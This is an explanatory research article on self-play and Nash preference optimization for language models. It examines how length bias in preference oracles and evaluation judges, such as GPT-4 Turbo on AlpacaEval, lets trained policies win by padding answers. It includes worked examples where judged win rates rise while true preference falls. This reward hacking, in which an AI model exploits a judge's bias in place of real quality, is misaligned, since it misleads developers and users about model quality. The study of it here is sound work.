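# Judge bias and length exploitation in the reported gains of Nash and self-play preference optimization

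## What do self-play preference methods optimize, and who judges the result?

Self-play preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge decides which are better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the winners. The best-known versions date from December 2023 to July 2024. They aim for what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, here a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time, so researchers also call them Nash methods. The published gains are mostly win rates against a fixed opponent, and a second language model usually picks the winner.

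The reported results depend on two judges. During training, the *preference oracle* decides which of two answers is better. It can be a person, a small model built for the purpose, or a large language model. The *evaluation judge* is the language model that picks winners on a benchmark after training. The model being trained is the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

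### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on an absolute scale. The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore starts from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose one. A reward model then learns to give every answer a score that accounts for the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

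P(y beats y′) = exp r(y) / [exp r(y) + exp r(y′)] = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. This penalty, called KL regularization, keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

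Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of r/β and rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty. Read backwards, the same relation assigns an implied reward to every policy. Putting that implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) on one pair of answers:

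loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The policy is π, the reference policy is π₀, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the winning and losing answers. Lowering the loss widens the probability gap between winner and loser, relative to the reference, and the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly have the most influence. The original DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Iterative DPO* repeats the procedure in rounds, each with new answers from the latest policy and new verdicts on them, which already looks much like self-play.

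### Preferences that run in a circle

Reward models and DPO both assume that preferences between answers come from a single score for each answer. Scores put answers in order, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doubt that human preferences follow this rule. They cite Amos Tversky (1969) on inconsistent choices by individuals, and Kenneth May (1954) on how a group's combined preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent.

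*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, a randomly chosen person prefers 2 to 1 with probability 2/3, because a third of the population always chooses 2 and the rest choose at random. Likewise, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2 with probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the group that prefers 2 to 1 is very slightly smaller than each of the others, the fitted reward model scores answer 1 slightly above the rest, and a policy that only maximizes reward always gives answer 1. If that group is slightly larger than the others instead, the policy always gives answer 2.

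The alternative is to drop the score and work with the preference probability itself. Let P(y beats y′) be the probability that the oracle prefers y to y′, and let P(π beats π′) be the average of that probability when π writes one answer and π′ writes the other. The *Nash policy* is then the solution of a max-min problem:

Nash policy = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

The Nash policy is the one with the highest worst-case score, meaning its score against whichever opponent does best against it. Any policy scores exactly one half against itself, and because the game is symmetric, the Nash policy scores at least one half against every opponent. In the example with three equal groups, it gives each answer a third of the time, and a small change in group sizes shifts those shares only a little. Social choice theorists call this solution the minimax winner or von Neumann winner.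 Some methods add a KL penalty for both players. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guarantee of one half then holds only if the penalty terms are negligible.

How much the change of target matters depends on how often real preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When a single score explains the choices, the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy are the same, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which Bradley-Terry reward models reach about 70% accuracy and models that compare two answers directly do clearly better. This is weak evidence for cycles, because seeing both answers at once gives a model an advantage even when the preferences contain no cycles.

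### One round of self-play

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, set out a typical round. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. The preference oracle compares these answers with one another, which yields a win share for each answer: its average probability of beating the sampled answers. Training then moves the policy towards

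new π(y) ∝ old π(y) × exp[ η × P(y beats old π) ]

where η sets the size of the step. In practice Wu and colleagues fit the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability to η times the win share minus one half, so an answer that wins half its comparisons stays where it was. With η set to 1 for illustration, an answer with a win share of 80% becomes about 1.35 times as probable, and one with a win share of 20% drops to about 0.74 times its old probability. The new policy answers the next batch of prompts, and the round begins again.

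Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Zhang and colleagues instead run a knockout tournament among eight answers, which takes eleven comparisons, and train the policy only on the overall winner and the overall loser.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two-player preference game needs only one model, playing against itself. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, two players who start from the same policy and follow the same rule make identical updates in every round, so one model can stand in for both. The average of its policies over many rounds approaches the Nash policy. However, the proof takes the preference oracle P as given, so it holds equally whether P reflects careful human judgement or a bias toward bullet points.

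The main methods differ chiefly in how they carry out the update:

- Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues in December 2023, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy.
- SPO, from Swamy and colleagues in January 2024, uses the win share directly as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning; its tests were on simulated control tasks, not on language models.
- DNO, which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, introduced in April, works in large batches and in practice uses the DPO loss.
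- SPPO, from Wu and colleagues in 2024, fits the probability of each answer to its win share, as described above.
- INPO, from Zhang and colleagues in July 2024, learns from plain win-or-lose verdicts on pairs and so has no need to estimate win shares.

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) introduces ONPO, a successor to INPO with a faster guaranteed rate of convergence to the Nash policy.

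### The benchmark and its judge

The DNO, SPPO and INPO papers all report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes. Its 805 prompts were chosen to represent what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo then reads both answers and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The *raw win rate* is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

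According to *AlpacaEval*'s documentation on PyPI, the judge replies with a single token, and the software converts the token probabilities into a continuous preference. A narrow preference therefore adds less to the win rate than a confident one. The software also shuffles the order of the two answers, since judges may favour whichever comes first.

The designers at first left length and style uncontrolled because they had found that people and model judges had similar leanings. The figures in the PyPI documentation, which concern an older GPT-4 judge, support this. When the lengths clearly differed, the judge picked the longer answer 68% of the time and human annotators did so 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, the judge chose it 69% of the time and the annotators 61%. A rule that always picks the longest answer agrees with the majority of annotators in 62.2% of cases,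 compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. According to the documentation, the human leaning may come more from how the annotations were collected than from what people want, which is plausible but hard to check from these data.

A small bias in a judge does little harm until people try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues report that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores considerably through features such as length, in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Since March 2024, AlpacaEval's default score has been a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

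### Two places for a bias to enter

The line-up of judges differs from method to method. SPO is missing from this table because its experiments involved no language models.

| Method | Preference oracle in training | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Learned preference model for summaries | PaLM 2 Large |
| DNO | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| SPPO | PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
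| INPO | Preference model based on Llama-3-8B, or a Bradley-Terry reward model | GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2.0 |

*Length bias* is a tendency to prefer longer answers beyond what their content merits. If neither the oracle nor the evaluation judge has it, longer answers win only when the extra text is worth having. If only the oracle has it, training pads the answers but the evaluation judge does not reward the padding, so a disappointing benchmark result exposes the fault. If only the evaluation judge has it, training does not reward padding as such, but any method that lengthens answers for some other reason still gets a bonus, which distorts comparisons between methods.

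The worst case is when the training signal and the benchmark share a bias. Training then pushes the policy towards the feature that the benchmark over-rewards. The win rate rises, but we can't tell from the win rate alone how much of the rise comes from the bias rather than from better responses.

DNO is the most obvious candidate for this last case, since its oracle and its evaluation judge are closely related models. SPPO uses an unrelated oracle, which makes a shared bias less likely but does not rule it out. Two models of different origin can learn the same bias if the comparisons they were trained on are biased in the same way.

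### A reward that only measures length

Evidence of how much a model can gain from length alone predates all of these methods. In October 2023, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined ordinary RLHF on Llama-7B, a small model even then. The study used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and three datasets of comparisons: WebGPT, with 19,600 human judgments of long answers to open questions; Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers judged by upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 machine-generated pairs from conversations.

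The preference labels in all three datasets mildly favor length. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models trained on these labels had a strong length bias. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|. It is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long (L is between 120 and 250, depending on the collection) and ignores the answer's content. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per collection. The table gives the win rate over the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

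| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The reward that ignored content came within two points of the learned reward in every comparison. In a separate analysis, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins of similar length and measured how much of the improvement in the learned reward remained within the bins. It was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift towards longer answers.

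The simulated annotators may not have been judging by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untrained answers ran to 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, by keeping the policy close to ordinary text, makes it lengthen answers with description instead of repetition. If so, some of the gain from the length-only reward came from added content. They also warn that the simulated annotators may have been biased toward length, in which case the learned rewards and the final judge shared that bias.

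The dependence on length is not always unavoidable. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons by length before training the reward model, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and still beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on two other datasets. On RLCD, the resulting policy won only 44% of the time against standard PPO, and on WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the right answer 52.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

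## What does a Nash method converge to when the judge is biased?

Singhal and colleagues found their length bias in ordinary RLHF, not in a Nash method. Munos and colleagues mention the potential to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended, as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly. The Nash game removes problems caused by reducing comparisons to a single score, but any bias in the comparisons themselves remains in the payoff being optimized.

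### What the convergence proofs take as given

As before, P denotes the oracle's preference probabilities. P* denotes true preferences, meaning the probability that people who judge two answers on their merits prefer one to the other. The convergence proofs for Nash methods, including the self-play proof by Swamy and colleagues, concern only P.

Wu and colleagues prove their result for the *duality gap*, which is the highest win rate any opponent can reach against a policy minus the policy's win rate against its worst opponent. The gap is zero only for a Nash policy. After T rounds of SPPO, the average of the policies has a gap of order 1/√T, if the model can fit each round's update exactly and the step size shrinks as 1/√T. Munos and colleagues prove a stronger result for Nash-MD, which covers the latest policy and not only the average. The latest policy's KL distance from the equilibrium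 of the KL-regularized game is at most 8/[β²(T+1)] for a penalty of strength β. Rosset and colleagues show that each exact DNO update beats the previous policy by a margin that grows with the distance the policy has moved. All of these win rates are measured under P.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), early theory assumed either a known preference model, as Munos and colleagues did, or one that belonged to a finite set of candidates. Later work mostly improved the algorithms. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the latest policy converges in a more realistic setting, where training adjusts a model's parameters instead of setting each answer's probability separately. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) again assumes that an oracle exists and defines the duality gap relative to it. Results like these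 show how reliably a method reaches the equilibrium of P, but not how good that equilibrium is under P*.

### A bound on the damage

A short argument connects the two. Suppose that P and P* differ by at most e on every pair of answers, and let π be the Nash policy under P. Then for any opponent π′,

P*(π beats π′) ≥ P(π beats π′) − e ≥ 1/2 − e

The first inequality holds because a win rate between policies is an average over pairs of answers, and moving from P to P* lowers each term by at most e. The second is the Nash property. If the oracle is never off by more than 5 percentage points, its Nash policy wins at least 45% of true comparisons against any opponent. A policy that has not fully converged, and is guaranteed only 1/2 − g under P, is guaranteed 1/2 − g − e under P*. More rounds of training reduce g but not e.

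"Every pair" is a demanding condition because it includes answers that nobody has sampled, whereas tests of judges report average agreement with people on a fixed set of comparisons. A judge can do well on such a test and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of answer, and training pushes the model toward whatever answers the judge overrates. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play against a judge that has no reference answer. The resulting errors were semantic rather than superficial. Prompting the judge to recompute the answer did not remove them, and combining several judges' scores did not withstand adversarial self-play.

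### A padded answer

A small example shows how this plays out. Suppose the oracle compares answers by quality and length:

P(y beats y′) = σ(quality gap + 0.6 × length gap)

True preference follows the same formula without the length term. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model real judges in the same way, by adding a deviation to the log-odds of human preference. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the quantity that σ converts into a probability.)

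Answer A has quality 1.0 and length 0. Answer B is a padded version with quality 0.7 and length 1, in arbitrary units. The oracle's score gap is −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3 in B's favor, so it prefers B 57.4% of the time. People prefer B 42.6% of the time.

The Nash policy under this oracle always gives B, because B beats A more than half the time and ties with itself. The oracle's error is 14.9 points, so the bound guarantees a true win rate of at least 35.1%, and the actual figure against a policy that always gives A is 42.6%. A smaller bias would do the same harm, because an unregularized Nash policy depends only on whether the oracle prefers B more or less than 50% of the time. With a length coefficient just above 0.3, the oracle prefers B slightly more than half the time, and the Nash policy still always gives B. The error is then only 7.4 points, and the true win rate of 42.6% is at the bound.

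Suppose a policy starts with 10% B and follows the multiplicative update that SPPO approximates, with step size 10. B's win share exceeds A's by 7.4 points regardless of the current mixture, so each round multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.744), or about 2.1.

| Rounds | Share of B | Win rate over the starting policy, oracle | Win rate over the starting policy, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
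| 1 | 19% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| 3 | 51% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 91% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

Each round improves the policy according to the oracle, as DNO guarantees, but makes it worse according to true preference. A developer who tracked progress with the same judge would not see the decline. The two columns mirror each other exactly only because the length bonus here is twice the quality gap.

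A step size of 10 is modest by practical standards. Wu and colleagues set theirs to 1,000, at which an exact update would take this policy to almost 100% B in one round. Real training only approximates the update, so we shouldn't expect a language model to move that fast. The direction of the shift is more realistic than its speed, because Wu and colleagues describe PairRM, the oracle they used for SPPO, as favoring longer answers.

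### What the KL penalty changes

For the game with a KL penalty, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the condition that the equilibrium policy π must satisfy:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + P(y beats π)/β + constant

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The equilibrium starts from the reference policy and raises each answer's probability in proportion to its win share against the equilibrium itself.

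With a reference policy of 10% B and a penalty of β = 0.1, the log-odds of B rise from −2.20 by 0.0744/0.1 = 0.74, which brings B to 19%. One unpenalized round in the table gives the same result, because dividing by 0.1 is the same as taking a step of size 10. Unlike the unpenalized policy, the penalized one then stays at 19%.

The penalty limits the damage considerably, but the policy still shifts the wrong way. With an unbiased oracle and the same penalty, B would fall from 10% to 5%, whereas the biased oracle nearly doubles the original 10%. A weaker penalty, β = 0.01, lets B reach 99.5%, while a very strong one keeps it near 10% but prevents the policy from learning much. The penalty depends only on distance from the reference policy, so it slows movement towards good answers and padded ones alike.

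### A reward model makes the same mistake

The oracle in this example is a Bradley-Terry model with the wrong scores. With the length bonus added to quality, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.3. A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty always gives B, as the Nash policy does.

The same holds for any number of answers. If a bias amounts to a fixed bonus for each answer on the log-odds scale, the answer with the highest biased score beats every other answer more than half the time. Voting theorists call this answer a Condorcet winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) ranks models using the same equilibrium, known in voting theory as a maximal lottery, and includes the standard result that a Condorcet winner receives all the probability. Solving a game instead of maximizing a reward therefore does not reduce this kind of bias.

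Munos and colleagues point out that maximizing reward and maximizing preference can lead to different policies even when a Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. This only happens when the policy is constrained, since an unconstrained policy can write the top-scoring answer every time. The KL penalty is one such constraint, and under it the game has an advantage because a win rate can't exceed one, while a reward score has no upper limit.

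A fair comparison needs penalties with the same effect on B, and a penalty of 0.4 on the reward scale gives the same 19% B as a penalty of 0.1 in the game. If B is instead an extremely long answer that the oracle scores 6 points above A and that the reference policy writes once in a million times, its share in the game rises only to about 1 in 7,000, because the oracle's win probability for it tops out near 100%. Under the reward, it makes up over 77% of the output. A game with a KL penalty is thus less exposed to a rare answer with an extremely high score, though moderate padding of ordinary answers gains just as much as before.

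### When the bias creates a cycle

Not every bias works like a fixed bonus. Suppose a different judge picks the better answer unless the length gap exceeds 1.5, when it picks the longer one. If we add an answer C with quality 0.4 and length 2, this judge prefers A to B and B to C, because each pair differs by only one unit of length. But it prefers C to A, because they differ by two.

This judge's preferences form a cycle, although true preferences follow quality, which ranks A first, then B, then C. If the judge always picks the same winner for a given pair, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against this mixture, any single answer wins one matchup, loses one and ties with itself, so no opponent can score above one half. The mixture wins only 42.7% of comparisons against a policy that always gives A when we use true preferences, calculated with the earlier logistic formula.

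The bound is uninformative here. The judge always picks C over A, but people would do so 35.4% of the time, so e is about 65 points and 1/2 − e is negative. Yet the cyclic judge does less harm than the earlier one, whose fixed length bonus would give C the top score of 1.6 and produce a policy that always gives C. That policy would win only 35.4% of human comparisons against A.

In a cycle of three answers, each answer's share of the mixture is proportional to the judge's margin between the other two. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C 57.4% of the time each, and C to A 90% of the time. The strong preference for C over A then benefits B, because B beats C. B gets 73% of the output, while A and C get about 14% each.

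Munos and colleagues recommend the equal mixture for their three groups of people, where it gives each group's favorite a fair share. Here the same mixture gives two inferior answers two thirds of the output because of how the judge handles length. P has the same circular pattern in both cases, so an algorithm that only queries P can't distinguish them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that even without a KL penalty, the equilibrium has to mix answers whenever no answer has majority support over each of the others. Varied output is therefore not evidence that the policy reflects varied human preferences. How often language-model judges produce cycles has to be measured.

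### What the game does protect against

The Nash policy has a real advantage over a reward model when human preferences are cyclic and the oracle reports them accurately. It also has an advantage in how it uses data. Munos and colleagues show that the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the answers in its training pairs, because it scores each answer by how it did against the other answers in those pairs. A preference model estimates the probability that one answer is preferred to another separately for each pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it recovers the same probabilities however the pairs were chosen, as long as every pair sometimes appears. Munos and colleagues add that the choice of pairs still affects accuracy when data is limited.

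The cyclic judge illustrates the difference, because Bradley-Terry scores fitted to its verdicts depend on how often each pair is compared, even though the judge stays the same. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, A, B and C get the same score. If the data contain only a fifth as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair, A scores 1.45 points above B, and B scores 1.45 above C. With five times as many, the order reverses, and C leads B by 0.9 points and B leads A by the same amount. Rosset and colleagues make the related point that, when training proceeds in rounds, a reward function fitted to old answers becomes outdated and easier to exploit as the policy changes. A preference model should suffer less from this.

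The equilibrium is also insensitive to duplicates. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* shows that copies of an answer split its share and leave the other answers' shares unchanged. Suppose a pool contains A, B and ten copies of C, and the answers are ranked by average win rate under the cyclic judge. B scores far above the rest because it beats all ten copies of C. The Nash shares are still a third for A, a third for B and a third for the copies of C combined.

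None of this helps with the padded answer, because more balanced sampling only gives a better estimate of the judge's mistaken 57.4% preference for B. The solution is also not always as stable as in the example with three groups of people. Near a tie between two answers, it jumps. The unregularized policy switches from always choosing A to always choosing B as the length coefficient goes from 0.29 to 0.31. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* also finds that the mixture can be sensitive to the size of the margins even when no preference changes direction, and proposes a version that guards against the worst case over a set of plausible populations.

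### Theory that allows for a faulty oracle

A few papers drop the assumption that the oracle is right. The closest to this question is *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026), which treats P as an imperfect stand-in for P* and measures the duality gap under P*. Its methods involve no training. For each prompt, a base model writes N answers, the oracle compares every pair, and the algorithm computes an equilibrium over those answers. Best-of-Nash computes the equilibrium exactly by linear programming, while Nash Mirror Descent approximates it with self-play updates.

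The guarantee depends on two quantities. The oracle's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between P and P* over pairs of answers drawn from the base model. Coverage, C, measures how thinly the base model spreads over the possible answers, and equals one divided by the probability of its least likely answer. With enough samples, the true duality gap is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. An average error is easier to estimate than the worst-case e, but using it requires the factor C because the equilibrium may favor answers that contributed very little to the average.

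In the padded example, with a base model that writes B 10% of the time, ε is 0.063 and C is 10. The bound for Best-of-Nash is then 1.9, which is uninformative because a duality gap can't exceed 1. The simple bound is 2e, or 0.30, and the true gap of the always-B policy is 0.15. A language model gives its least likely answers tiny probabilities, which makes C so large that the Best-of-Nash bound is useless as a guarantee in practice, but the formula still shows what the damage depends on.

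Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. They construct an oracle that slightly prefers one answer to all others and is equally consistent with two possible worlds, one where that answer is the best and one where a rival narrowly beats it. Because the algorithm gets the same verdicts in both worlds, it can do no better than split its output between the two answers, which leaves a gap of at least εC/(2√2) in one of the worlds. For a reward model, the best possible rate grows only with the square root of coverage, and only the coverage of the comparison policy matters. Oracle errors therefore do more harm in the worst case when general preferences are allowed. The experiments don't test the bound, because another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided the wins, and P* remained unknown.

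Research on corrupted feedback mostly addresses a different problem. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) analyzes a learner that repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins, while an adversary falsifies some of the results. The learner's average loss per round still goes to zero, provided that a Condorcet winner exists and that the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A constant length bias violates the second condition, because in the padded example it shifts the verdict in about 15% of comparisons of A with B for as long as training continues. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) splits the learner's total loss into one part from decisions under uncertainty and another from errors in the feedback, and a persistent bias keeps adding to the second part. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026)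 allows for a fixed fraction of corrupted data, but its game is between agents acting in a shared environment, not between policies competing for a judge's approval.

Du and colleagues show why calibrating the judge against human labels before training may not be a lasting remedy. A judge is calibrated if, among all the comparisons to which it assigns 57%, people agree with it about 57% of the time. The judge in the padded example assigns 57.4% to B over A. It assigns the same 57.4% to an answer that is 0.9 points better than its rival and one unit shorter, which people would prefer 71.1% of the time. In an equal mix of the two cases, people agree with the judge 56.8% of the time, so it appears well calibrated. If the comparisons then shift towards longer, worse answers, agreement drops towards 42.6%. Du and colleagues focus on researchers choosing which pairs to label, but self-play also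 changes the mix of comparisons, as the policy learns to write answers the judge prefers.

They estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation together, using some trusted human labels, and pick comparisons that help separate the two. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, this cut a proxy for the loss in policy quality by 29.1% relative to a matched design that ignored the problem when choosing pairs. The theory assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a known description of how the judge might deviate, so a bias outside that description can still go uncorrected.

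Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, correct the preference model directly with human verdicts. They first use the model to estimate how often a new policy would beat the reference policy. They then adjust that estimate using the model's errors on pairs that people have labeled, weighting each error by how much more often the new policy would write that answer than the reference policy did. The estimate converges to the truth if either the preference model or the estimated reference policy is correct. Given enough data, a biased judge therefore doesn't distort the estimate as long as the reference probabilities are right.

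In the padded example, the judge gives the always-B policy a 56.7% win rate over the reference. With enough human labels, the correction subtracts 13.4 points, giving the true 43.3%. But it relies on only the 18% of pairs that contain one A and one B, and it multiplies each judge error on those pairs by ten because the reference policy writes B only a tenth of the time. The rarer the new policy's preferred answers are under the reference policy, the fewer labels count and the noisier the estimate becomes, so Xu and colleagues cap the weights in practice. Their method is also designed only to beat the reference policy, not to find a Nash equilibrium.

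## How does length-controlled AlpacaEval correct for length, and where does it fail?

AlpacaEval's length-controlled (LC) win rate addresses length bias in the evaluation judge, not in the preference oracle. It adjusts the average of the judge's verdicts without changing any individual verdict.

### The regression

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

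P(m wins on x) = σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + φ × tanh(d/s) + [ψ_m − ψ_b] × γ_x )

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is m's advantage over b after accounting for length and the choice of prompt. In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, so an answer that is already much longer than b's gains little from another paragraph. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on m are associated with length. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. In it, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty matters for this pair of models.

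Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the LC win rate:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + [ψ_m − ψ_b] × γ_x )

For example, with no instruction term, a model term of −0.5, φ equal to 1, and model answers that are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the terms add up to 0.26, since tanh(1) is 0.76. The raw win rate is then about 56.5%. Without the length term, only −0.5 remains and the LC win rate is 37.8%, so a model that looked slightly better than the baseline would lose most comparisons at equal length.

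The difficulty of each prompt comes from a joint fit across all models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Every term changes sign when the two models swap places, so the baseline still scores 50% against itself, and any two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

The regression estimates φ by comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones across the 805 prompts. If the long answers win more often than the difficulty of their prompts would predict, the regression attributes this to length. That is correct only if the model's longer answers are not also better in content. If they are longer because they contain more useful content, the model's corrected score would lose some of the credit for that content.

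### The evidence in its favor

Dubois and colleagues tested how much a developer could change the score by prompting alone. They told several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the models' standard answers.

| Model | Raw win rate: verbose / standard / concise | LC win rate: verbose / standard / concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
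| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 / 15.8 / 9.4 | 33.8 / 30.2 / 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw rate varied by 41 points and its LC rate by fewer than 10. For Mixtral, the prompt had almost no effect after the correction. The correction did less for the other two models. The LC rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 varied by 12.2 points, compared with 13.8 for its raw rate, although the LC range is smaller relative to the score because the LC scores are higher. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, because a brief answer can leave out something useful.

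The LC rate also agrees better with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, with the rank correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also call Arena only a "silver standard", since its users may also respond to surface features.

In the new ranking, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Its answers averaged 1,140 characters, against the baseline's 2,049. Three open models trained with PairRM, the preference model that later served as SPPO's oracle, fell eight places each. Their answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters, and the largest drop in score was from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. Even so, these three models kept most of their raw score after the correction.

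### Models that are almost always longer

The correction works only if a model writes some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are not. Epidemiologists call this kind of requirement *positivity*. To estimate a treatment's effect, they need both treated and untreated patients of every relevant type. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check for positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the LC rate is an estimate for answers of a length the model never wrote.

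The earlier example shows how much this matters. When every answer is exactly one standard deviation longer, the verdicts only reveal that the model term plus 0.76φ equals 0.26. Many combinations satisfy this equation, and all of them fit the data equally well:

| Length coefficient φ | Model term | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 56.5% | 37.8% |
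| 2 | −1.26 | 56.5% | 22.1% |

A consistently long-winded model's answers still vary in length, but that variation may be of little use. Because of the tanh, an answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's has a length value of 0.96, and one three standard deviations longer has 0.995, so the regression must estimate φ from tiny differences in this value.

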